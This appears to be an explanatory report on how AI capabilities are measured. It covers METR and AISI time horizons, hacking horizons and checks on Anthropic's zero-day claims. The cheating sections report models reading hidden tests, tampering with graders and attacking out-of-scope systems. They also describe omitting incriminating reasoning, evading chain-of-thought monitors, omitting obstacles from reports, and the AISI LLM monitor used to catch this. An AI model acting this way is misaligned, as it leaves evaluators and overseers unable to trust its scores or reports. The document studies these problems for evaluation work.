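In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, so the lengths of the longest tasks are mostly estimates.

METR then recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows four of them, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

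| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the original tasks, but only 1.5 times as long on the new ones. A launch post that said the model had doubled its rival's horizon could have been accurate in December and wrong a few months later, even though neither model had changed.

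The new tasks also changed the apparent speed of progress. For models released since 2023, the horizon had doubled every 165 days on the original tasks (growth of about 4.6 times a year), but it doubled every 131 days on the new ones (about 6.9 times a year). The new doubling time lies within the old estimate's confidence interval, but the two sets share many tasks, so that interval is a poor guide to whether the change is due to chance. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so reflect a slightly different trend. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about seven months, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

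METR changed its testing software at the same time, but this made little difference. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. That is reassuring given how greatly the scaffold affected results on ARC-AGI-3, but METR compared only two general-purpose set-ups, neither tailored to one company's models.

Making a task ten times longer for a person does not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming a steady relationship between length and difficulty. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks of two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

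Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 had one of about 40 minutes in December 2024. Most of that tenfold rise crossed the flat stretch, so the chart probably exaggerates how much the models improved over that period. The growth since then lies beyond the flat stretch and is harder to dismiss.

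### Time horizons for hacking

AISI uses its short exercises to calculate a separate horizon for hacking, which is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes of expert work.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then greatly exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump.

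AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that old and new models face the same conditions. The cap is a fortieth of the 100 million tokens AISI allows on the cyber ranges, so the time horizons understate what a determined attacker could get from the same models.

A separate study suggests that a token cap can greatly reduce a model's measured horizon. Lyptus Research, a small Australian non-profit, applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that with two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours, and that with ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

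Lyptus found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours would take about ten months, but a fivefold increase in the budget produced the same increase. Anyone comparing two laboratories' hacking horizons therefore needs to know the budget each one used.

The horizons depend heavily on how the models are tested. In June 2025 Sean Peters, who later founded Lyptus, estimated a 50% hacking horizon of only six minutes for the best models of the time. Peters (2025) acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons* that this study gave the models only one attempt at each task. Ten months of growth at Lyptus's rate would have raised six minutes to only about 20, so most of the difference between six minutes and three hours must come from how the two studies tested the models.

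The doubling times agree much better. Peters's first study estimated about five months, Lyptus 5.7 months and AISI 4.7 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons for software. These studies share a method and probably some of its faults, but they all found rapid growth using different tasks and people.

### Why the tests ran out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks that it mostly fails. Without them, the data cover only the upper part of the curve, and the estimated horizon depends on how testers assume the curve continues past the longest task.

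Within weeks of METR's new release, its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. Lee gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model could therefore be roughly level with Opus 4.5, or it could complete tasks that take a person more than a working week.

With so little data, small technical choices can change the results more. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its published measurements. The mistake was in its regularization, a mathematical penalty that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes.

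METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added this estimate to the chart in May with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate shows that the model was very capable, but the test could not distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a 32-hour one.

AISI reached the same limit. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, despite the low token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Without the cap, the models failed too rarely for AISI to calculate a horizon.

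### Whether a few tasks decide the result

During 2025, the leading models' horizons rose from about one hour to more than four. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from that December, pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. The topics were public, and most of the tasks were capture-the-flag exercises or machine-learning problems. A laboratory could raise its models' horizons by training them on similar tasks, perhaps unintentionally, because it would want them to be good at such work anyway.

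The post uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to show how much a few tasks can matter. The model solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. It had solved none of the six tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve. Most of the six were hacking exercises, which Anthropic may have avoided training it on for safety reasons.

The post also suggested that the logistic curve alone might have produced the exponential trend. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves gave an exponential trend too. Another commenter estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve and got a similar trend with wider margins of error. According to the METR employee, the trend arises because the task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and models solve a steadily growing share of the tasks.

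That answers the objection about the curve but also explains why a few tasks have so much influence. One commenter noted that GPT-5 solved about 70% of METR's original tasks and Opus 4.5 about 75%, yet their time horizons differed by a factor of two.

METR largely accepts the complaint about the number of tasks. According to its January note, it was unclear whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and there was little sense in asking whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. METR argues that the long-run trend matters more than any model's exact position. If the contractors were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

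This defence is weaker for the recent acceleration. METR estimated, rather than measured, how long most of the longest tasks take humans. If those estimates are too high, they will inflate the newest models' results but hardly change those of older models, which could not solve these tasks. Recent progress will then seem faster than it was.

METR also concedes much of the point about training. Laboratories can train their models on any task that a program can grade, so they train them on a great deal of similar work. The measured ability would still be real, but horizons probably overstate how well models handle work that can't be graded automatically.

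In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin puts more weight on this last problem. METR's tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences.

Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar, and that a model at the top of the 50% chart may still have far to go at 80% or 95%. He is right, but METR's data can't establish how far. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve as the 50% one, so it isn't a separate measurement. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can even end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the curve becomes flatter. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

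By November 2026, Naam had also estimated horizons from real work, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores were 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one.

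Part of the gap arises because METR timed general programmers. Naam cites an estimate that specialists can be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap, which fits METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass automatic tests.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is a more serious challenge because METR considers the growth rate its most reliable result. But a few months of data from one company are not enough to show that the trend is wrong, and employees may give a model harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

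### What METR and AISI use by late 2026

METR's new set of tasks includes much longer ones, and METR has also begun to measure other things (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 20, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The rise from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours to about 40 hours in seven months implies a doubling time of four months, so the new result roughly continues the old trend despite the change of tasks.

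The update also includes work that people have to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on software tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model can decide which research is worth doing.

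METR also measures ability in money instead of hours. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tried this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

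METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run and measured expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved a gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. Unlike a pass-or-fail task, the contest has no fixed top score. But the estimate of human cost is very uncertain, the result covers a single project, and the models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

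AISI now relies more on cyber ranges, including Zero Energy, the network with no planted route, which both Astra models broke into. It does not convert these results into time horizons, because it has too few ranges to fit a curve. In May it said it would also add active defences.

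## When the model cheats on the test

Time horizons depend heavily on a few long, difficult tasks, which are also the tasks where models seem most likely to cheat. A grader can check whether an attempt reached the goal, but usually not how. If a model looks up the answer to a programming problem and submits it, the hidden tests pass and the grader records a success, even though the model hasn't shown it can solve the problem.

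Cheating has a similar effect to contamination, but the model obtains the answer during the test. Testers have caught models looking up published solutions, reading hidden tests, tampering with the software that scores them and attacking computers outside the permitted targets. Researchers often call this reward hacking. NIST, the US government's standards institute, considers the problem especially serious for agents, because a model that can run code or use the internet can reach a goal in many ways the tester never intended.

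### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, 2026, METR (2026) published the results of testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release. OpenAI had given METR the final checkpoint, a second version with fewer safety restrictions, and access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR ran the model on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some attempts the model obtained information about a task's hidden tests. On another task it found hidden code that showed the expected answer.

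METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. This time it also calculated what would happen under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

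The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At METR's recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, horizons would take about 20 months to grow that much. The upper end of the middle estimate, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

Suppose a model attempts a long task six times. It cheats in four attempts, and in the other two it succeeds once and fails once. Its success rate is 1 in 6 (17%) if cheating counts as failure, 1 in 2 (50%) if the tester discards the attempts with cheating, and 5 in 6 (83%) if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so the choice of how to count cheating on a few tasks like this can change it a lot.

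Each rule is defensible but assumes something about what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model did not do what the task asked. But a model that could have solved the problem and found a shortcut first will score too low.

Discarding the cheating attempts avoids that penalty. It gives the right answer if, without cheating, the model would have succeeded as often in those attempts as it did in its honest ones. This is doubtful, because models probably cheat most when they are stuck, so the remaining attempts would overstate the model's ability. Discarding also left METR with no attempts on several informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

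Counting cheating as success suits someone who cares only whether the model reaches the goal. A company defending its network, for example, can't expect an attacker to obey rules. But this approach depends on similar shortcuts existing outside the test. Most real programming projects have no hidden answer to find, so it is the hardest of the three approaches to justify for measuring software skills.

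All three estimates also depend on how well METR detected the cheating. Any cheating it missed counts as an honest success under every rule, so even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high.

The Decoder concluded from the results that Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, was still ahead. The data are too weak to support this, because the two models' confidence intervals largely overlap.

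METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous, so it used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's text. The conclusion is plausible, but the outside evaluation relied partly on OpenAI's own numbers to reach it.

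### How often models try to cheat

In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined five models on capture-the-flag tasks. AISI counted any action that was out of scope or against the rules as cheating, whether or not the model seemed to intend deception, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The last column shows the Wilson interval for each rate, based on 475 runs per model.

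| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat | Compatible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 6–11% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the gaps between neighbouring models could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's models mostly cheated by searching the internet or attacking systems that were not the target, while Anthropic's more often got around the restrictions of the test environment.

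AISI found no clear link between ability and cheating. Mythos Preview is much better at hacking than Opus 4.7, yet it tried to cheat slightly less often. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports mixed results from other research. Two studies found that more capable models generally cheat more, though one found an exception in GPT models and the other in Claude models. A third found the opposite.

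AISI could not read every run closely, so it used another language model as a monitor. The monitor read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning where AISI had access to it, and labelled individual actions and the run as a whole. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had already identified.

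Missed cases are why AISI describes its rates as lower bounds. If a monitor catches a share *r* of all cheating runs, and a share *q* of the runs it flags really involve cheating, then

true rate = reported rate × *q* ÷ *r*.

If the monitor catches 80% of cases and raises no false alarms, correcting for the missed cases would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 12.6% to 15.8%. False alarms inflate the rates, so the rates are lower bounds only if AISI removed most of the false alarms. The monitor may also do worse in practice than on its test examples, because those contained only the kinds of cheating that people had recognised.

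When asked, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding.

Reading the models' reasoning was not enough to catch the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model controls when it reasons in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. In other runs, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

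These rates of 8% to 14% count attempts to cheat, many of which fail, so they do not mean that AISI's published hacking scores are inflated by the same amount. AISI's staff manually review transcripts for every capability evaluation they publish, and to the best of AISI's knowledge, no successful cheat has counted towards its reported results. Capture-the-flag scores deserve less trust when testers do not check for cheating.

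### How many successes are genuine

To judge how much cheating inflates a score, a reader needs to know what share of the successes involved cheating. METR published such a figure in its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026, after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On tasks that take people more than eight hours, the agent had cheated in at least 16% of the runs that appeared to succeed. METR repeated the finding in its progress report for March to June. At that rate of cheating, if a grader reported 50% success on such tasks, the genuine rate would be at most 42%.

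This figure and AISI's rates have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, succeeds honestly in 20 and cheats in ten, and five of the cheats work. It cheated in 10% of its attempts, but cheating produced 20% of its 25 recorded successes. If the tasks are harder and it succeeds honestly only five times, the same five cheats make up half of its successes. A modest rate of cheating can therefore badly distort results on the hardest tasks, which laboratories and testers use to show that a new model has advanced.

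Some benchmarks fare much worse than METR's 16%. In June 2026 the code-editor company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successes instead of working one out. Cursor competes with Anthropic for programmers' business, and an AI auditor can make mistakes, but the figure seems unlikely to be so wrong that the problem is minor.

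A model that looks up a solution might still have solved the task without it, though. When Dan and colleagues repaired Pro and blocked such lookups, the later Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%. Opus 5 is a stronger model and the repaired tasks were clearer, so the result doesn't show how Opus 4.8 would have done. But it suggests that models sometimes look up answers they could have found themselves, and that preventing lookups is better than correcting the score afterwards.

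Cheating is difficult to prevent, however. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked one source of published solutions, their agents tried to get around the block. On an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

### Unclear rules and real skill

Some violations are partly the tester's fault. When the instructions leave the scope vague, the test partly measures how the model interprets it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that AISI tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they explicitly ruled it out.

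But vague instructions do not fully explain the violations. In a subset of runs especially likely to lead to violations, Astra's reasoning addressed the scope every time, yet the model still often went ahead. It frequently asked for permission, but in 27% of cases it proceeded after only automated replies. Its reasoning also often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, which it was, so Astra might behave differently in a real one.

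Clear instructions have not always helped this much. In tests that METR ran in 2025, a model cheated in 80% of attempts, both with the original prompt and when the prompt added "Please do not cheat." The figure was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. The samples were probably small, so the increase may be chance, but neither instruction stopped the cheating.

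Breaking the rules can also take skill. A model that looks up a published answer shows little hacking ability, but one that breaks into the system running the test may show a great deal. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to build an exploit from the vulnerability it had been given, then ran its own code using a different vulnerability it remembered in the same software. OpenAI cites this as a reason Astra's perfect score may be inflated. The exploit is good evidence that Astra can attack that version of the software, but poor evidence that it can exploit a newly disclosed flaw.

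How testers should score cheating therefore depends on the claim they are checking. To assess danger, they should record what a model achieved by forbidden methods as well as permitted ones, because an attacker could use both. When comparing coding agents for sale, they should give no credit for answers the model looked up, because customers mostly bring problems that nobody has solved yet.

### What a published score should disclose

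In its card for Astra, OpenAI describes different rules for handling cheating on several tests. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exercises built from known vulnerabilities, the model earns credit only if it captures the flag and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended vulnerability. The route Astra took on ExploitBench would therefore have earned no credit on ExploitGym. OpenAI also kept the ExploitGym environment offline to reduce cheating. On PostTrainBench Lite, which tests whether an agent can improve a small language model, a judge looks for forbidden methods and gives a zero to any attempt that used them.

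OpenAI also directly tested how often models cheat. For the hardest ExploitGym problems, it planted a second flag as a shortcut in a system outside the permitted target. Reaching this flag took about as much effort as some of the benchmark's easier problems. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, far above the 12.6% AISI had found on its broader set of tasks. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

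This is encouraging, but the test involved only two planted systems, and OpenAI cautions that it provides limited evidence about other tasks. AISI's results for Astra, in the same card, show that the model does leave the permitted scope in other situations.

A low rate of detected cheating could also mean that a model has become better at hiding it. In June METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. It warned that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour in future models might be a reason for more concern. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra includes less incriminating information in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. According to passages from the GPT-6.2 system card quoted by Mowshowitz, Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than its predecessor in some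 tests and is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This doesn't show that the new models secretly cheat more, but it makes a low rate of detected cheating less reassuring.

Anthropic also reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, during an online research test called BrowseComp, worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers. Rogero counts two successful and 16 failed attempts. Such disclosures show that a particular score needed correcting, but they don't help readers much in judging other scores unless the laboratory explains how it searched for cheating.

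A published score should therefore come with the rule for counting cheating attempts and the method for finding them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how much the method matters. On one group of tasks, METR began by inspecting only unusually high scores. It then read every run on the three kinds of task where it had found cheating, and discovered many more attempts. The first search had missed most of these because they had failed. On pass-or-fail tasks an unusually high score is impossible, so METR used another model to flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms.

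Readers also need to know what share of the transcripts people reviewed and how they chose them. If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen successes and find no cheating, the share of all successes that are illegitimate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

If reviewers read 50 transcripts and find no cheating, the model could still be cheating in up to about 6% of runs. Reading 300 lowers that limit to about 1%. Both figures assume that the reviewers recognise every case they see. Reading transcripts takes time, and AISI warns that fast release schedules may not give outside testers enough time.

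A laboratory that can't decide which scoring rule is right could publish scores under the two extremes, one counting detected cheating as failure and the other counting it as success. If the scores are close, the detected cheating makes little difference to the claim.

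## Claims to have found unknown software flaws

Anthropic began testing its models on real software partly to avoid contamination. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when asked to exploit known flaws in Linux, Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published instructions, which don't exist for previously unknown flaws (zero-days).

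Laboratories count such flaws at different points between the first suspicion and the released fix, and the number shrinks enormously along the way.

### From a suspicion to a fix

A claimed vulnerability can pass through six stages:

1. Candidate: the model reports that some code looks vulnerable.
2. Reproduced failure: someone runs the program as the model describes, and it crashes or misbehaves.
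3. Confirmed flaw: a person who understands the code agrees that this is a mistake and not a documented limitation.
4. Confirmed vulnerability: the maintainers agree that an attacker could use the mistake to do harm, and they rate its severity. They may also give it a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.
5. Working exploit: someone shows that an attack succeeds.
6. Released fix: the maintainers publish a corrected version, although users remain exposed until they install it.

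Many flaws skip a stage. Maintainers often fix a vulnerability without anyone building an exploit for it.

One of Anthropic's internal tests shows how much a reported result depends on which stage of an attack is counted. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-level scale. The model caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and a handful at the next two, and it reached the fifth level, full control of the program, in ten cases. Either "about 600 failures" or "ten takeovers" would have been an accurate headline. The older Claude Opus 4.6 caused about 250 crashes at the lowest levels, one at the third level and no takeovers.

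### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

On April 7, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found "thousands" of zero-days in a few weeks, many of them critical. The company said they included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that the model had found nearly all of them without human steering. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software first.

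Most of these thousands of suspected flaws were still unconfirmed. Professional reviewers hired by Anthropic had examined 198 reports by hand, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% and coming within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the rest, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. Anthropic sent the most severe-looking reports to reviewers first, so the 198 were not a random sample.

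The best-known example was a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Mythos Preview found it during a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The $20,000 total is therefore the fairer figure. If there were 40 findings, each cost about $500, not counting the cost of paying people to check them.

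The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine, so finding it is good evidence that the model can spot subtle mistakes, but not that it can break into a machine. The evidence for exploitation came from other tests. In one, Anthropic gave its models flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already fixed. Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These were not complete attacks on Firefox, because the test left out the sandbox, the barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. But both models worked on the same flaws, so this is a better comparison than totals from separate searches.

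At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest and published hashes of its reports instead. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different document that produces the same string. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one from April.

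A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the document on the earlier date, but not that the flaw is serious or even real. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the file could be empty. They listed only 15 hashes in April, compared with thousands of claimed flaws. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of notifying the maintainers, so findings that Anthropic has not yet reported have no publication deadline.

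### What others have confirmed since

In May Anthropic opened a public dashboard of its findings in open-source software. As of May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities, and maintainers had fixed 97 of them (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The table shows Anthropic's figures for November 2 (Anthropic, 2026), which cover flaws found by all Claude models, not just Mythos Preview.

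| Stage | Findings | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Claude models |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Security firms hired by Anthropic |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The same firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic and the firms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Fixed | 629 | Maintainers |

In April, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the model could find "tens of thousands" of vulnerabilities. That figure corresponds to the first row of the table, and "thousands" corresponds to the third. Hundreds of flaws have been fixed so far.

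Maintainers had fixed only 1.7% of the candidates, but that figure doesn't show how many were real flaws. The security firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and they confirmed 94.2% of those. Most of the delay comes from the time people need to check, report and repair flaws. The rows also aren't successive stages of one process, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without outside review. Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers.

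The 94.2% is also less impressive than it looks. It includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic describes the number of fixes as a more reliable but slow measure.

Severity ratings have held up less well. An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on May 22, reports on 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were that severe. Reviewers had agreed much more closely with the model's ratings in the 198 reports behind the April extrapolation. If the 62.4% rate holds for all 6,202 flaws with those ratings, about 3,870 are severe. "Thousands" of severe flaws was therefore a reasonable estimate, but by late May reviewers had confirmed 1,094.

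Maintainers rated the flaws lower still. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, compared their ratings with Claude's about five months after the launch. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The maintainers usually know best how people use their software, so a count of severe flaws based on the model's own ratings is probably too high.

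Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's ledger of individual findings listed 245 as withdrawn and only 202 as fixed, and so questioned the company's true-positive rate, then 91.4%. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the 245 are 9% of the 2,736 findings then in the ledger, close to the 8.6% that would be expected at that rate. But maintainers had not finished with most of the other findings, so the share of withdrawals could still rise.

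It is harder to explain why Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws when its ledger showed 202. Garrity suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger carefully enough. In 18 cases, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it, which suggests that other people were finding some of the same flaws.

Outsiders can now check far more than they could at the launch. In April VulnCheck found 40 CVE records credited to Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly attributed to Glasswing. By November Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE numbers, and about 95 of the corresponding records were public. These include flaws in widely used software such as Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSSL and PostgreSQL. One critical flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity.

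In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier responded to the May figures by complaining that maintainers had fixed almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. The public records partly address this complaint for open-source software, but they do not cover the partners' own products. Anthropic says that about 50 organisations had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in those products by May. Cloudflare, for example, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe, and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Few partners have published enough for anyone else to check such figures.

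### Firefox

Mozilla is an exception. It announced in April that Mythos Preview had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. SecurityWeek noted in *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* that the official list credited only three CVE records to Claude, and inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* shows that this inference was wrong. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally, so a count of CVE records can greatly understate the number of flaws. Three CVE records in that release covered 316 bugs. Three other records, credited to Claude, were for older reports that Anthropic had sent separately. Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low.

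Mozilla usually rates a bug's severity by the type of memory error it causes and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it, so a high rating does not mean that anyone has built an exploit. A real attack on Firefox normally has to combine several flaws. In Mozilla's logs, the model also repeatedly tried one way of escaping the sandbox and failed because the developers had already closed that route by changing the browser's design.

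The Firefox claim is among the best supported, because Mozilla's engineers judged and fixed every bug, and Mozilla made 12 of the normally confidential reports public. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

It is harder to say how much of this increase is due to Mythos Preview. Anthropic points out that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws for Firefox 150 as it had for Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla had built a much better scaffold in the meantime, and it credits both the models and its own methods. Mozilla had already found many serious bugs with Opus 4.6, and it did not report what the older model would have found with the same set-up and budget.

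### curl

The results for curl were much less impressive. Curl is a program and library for transferring data, with roughly 30 billion installations. In May its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received the results of a Mythos Preview scan of the code, run by someone with access. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) reports that the scan covered 178,000 lines and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, the curl team accepted one, which was of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

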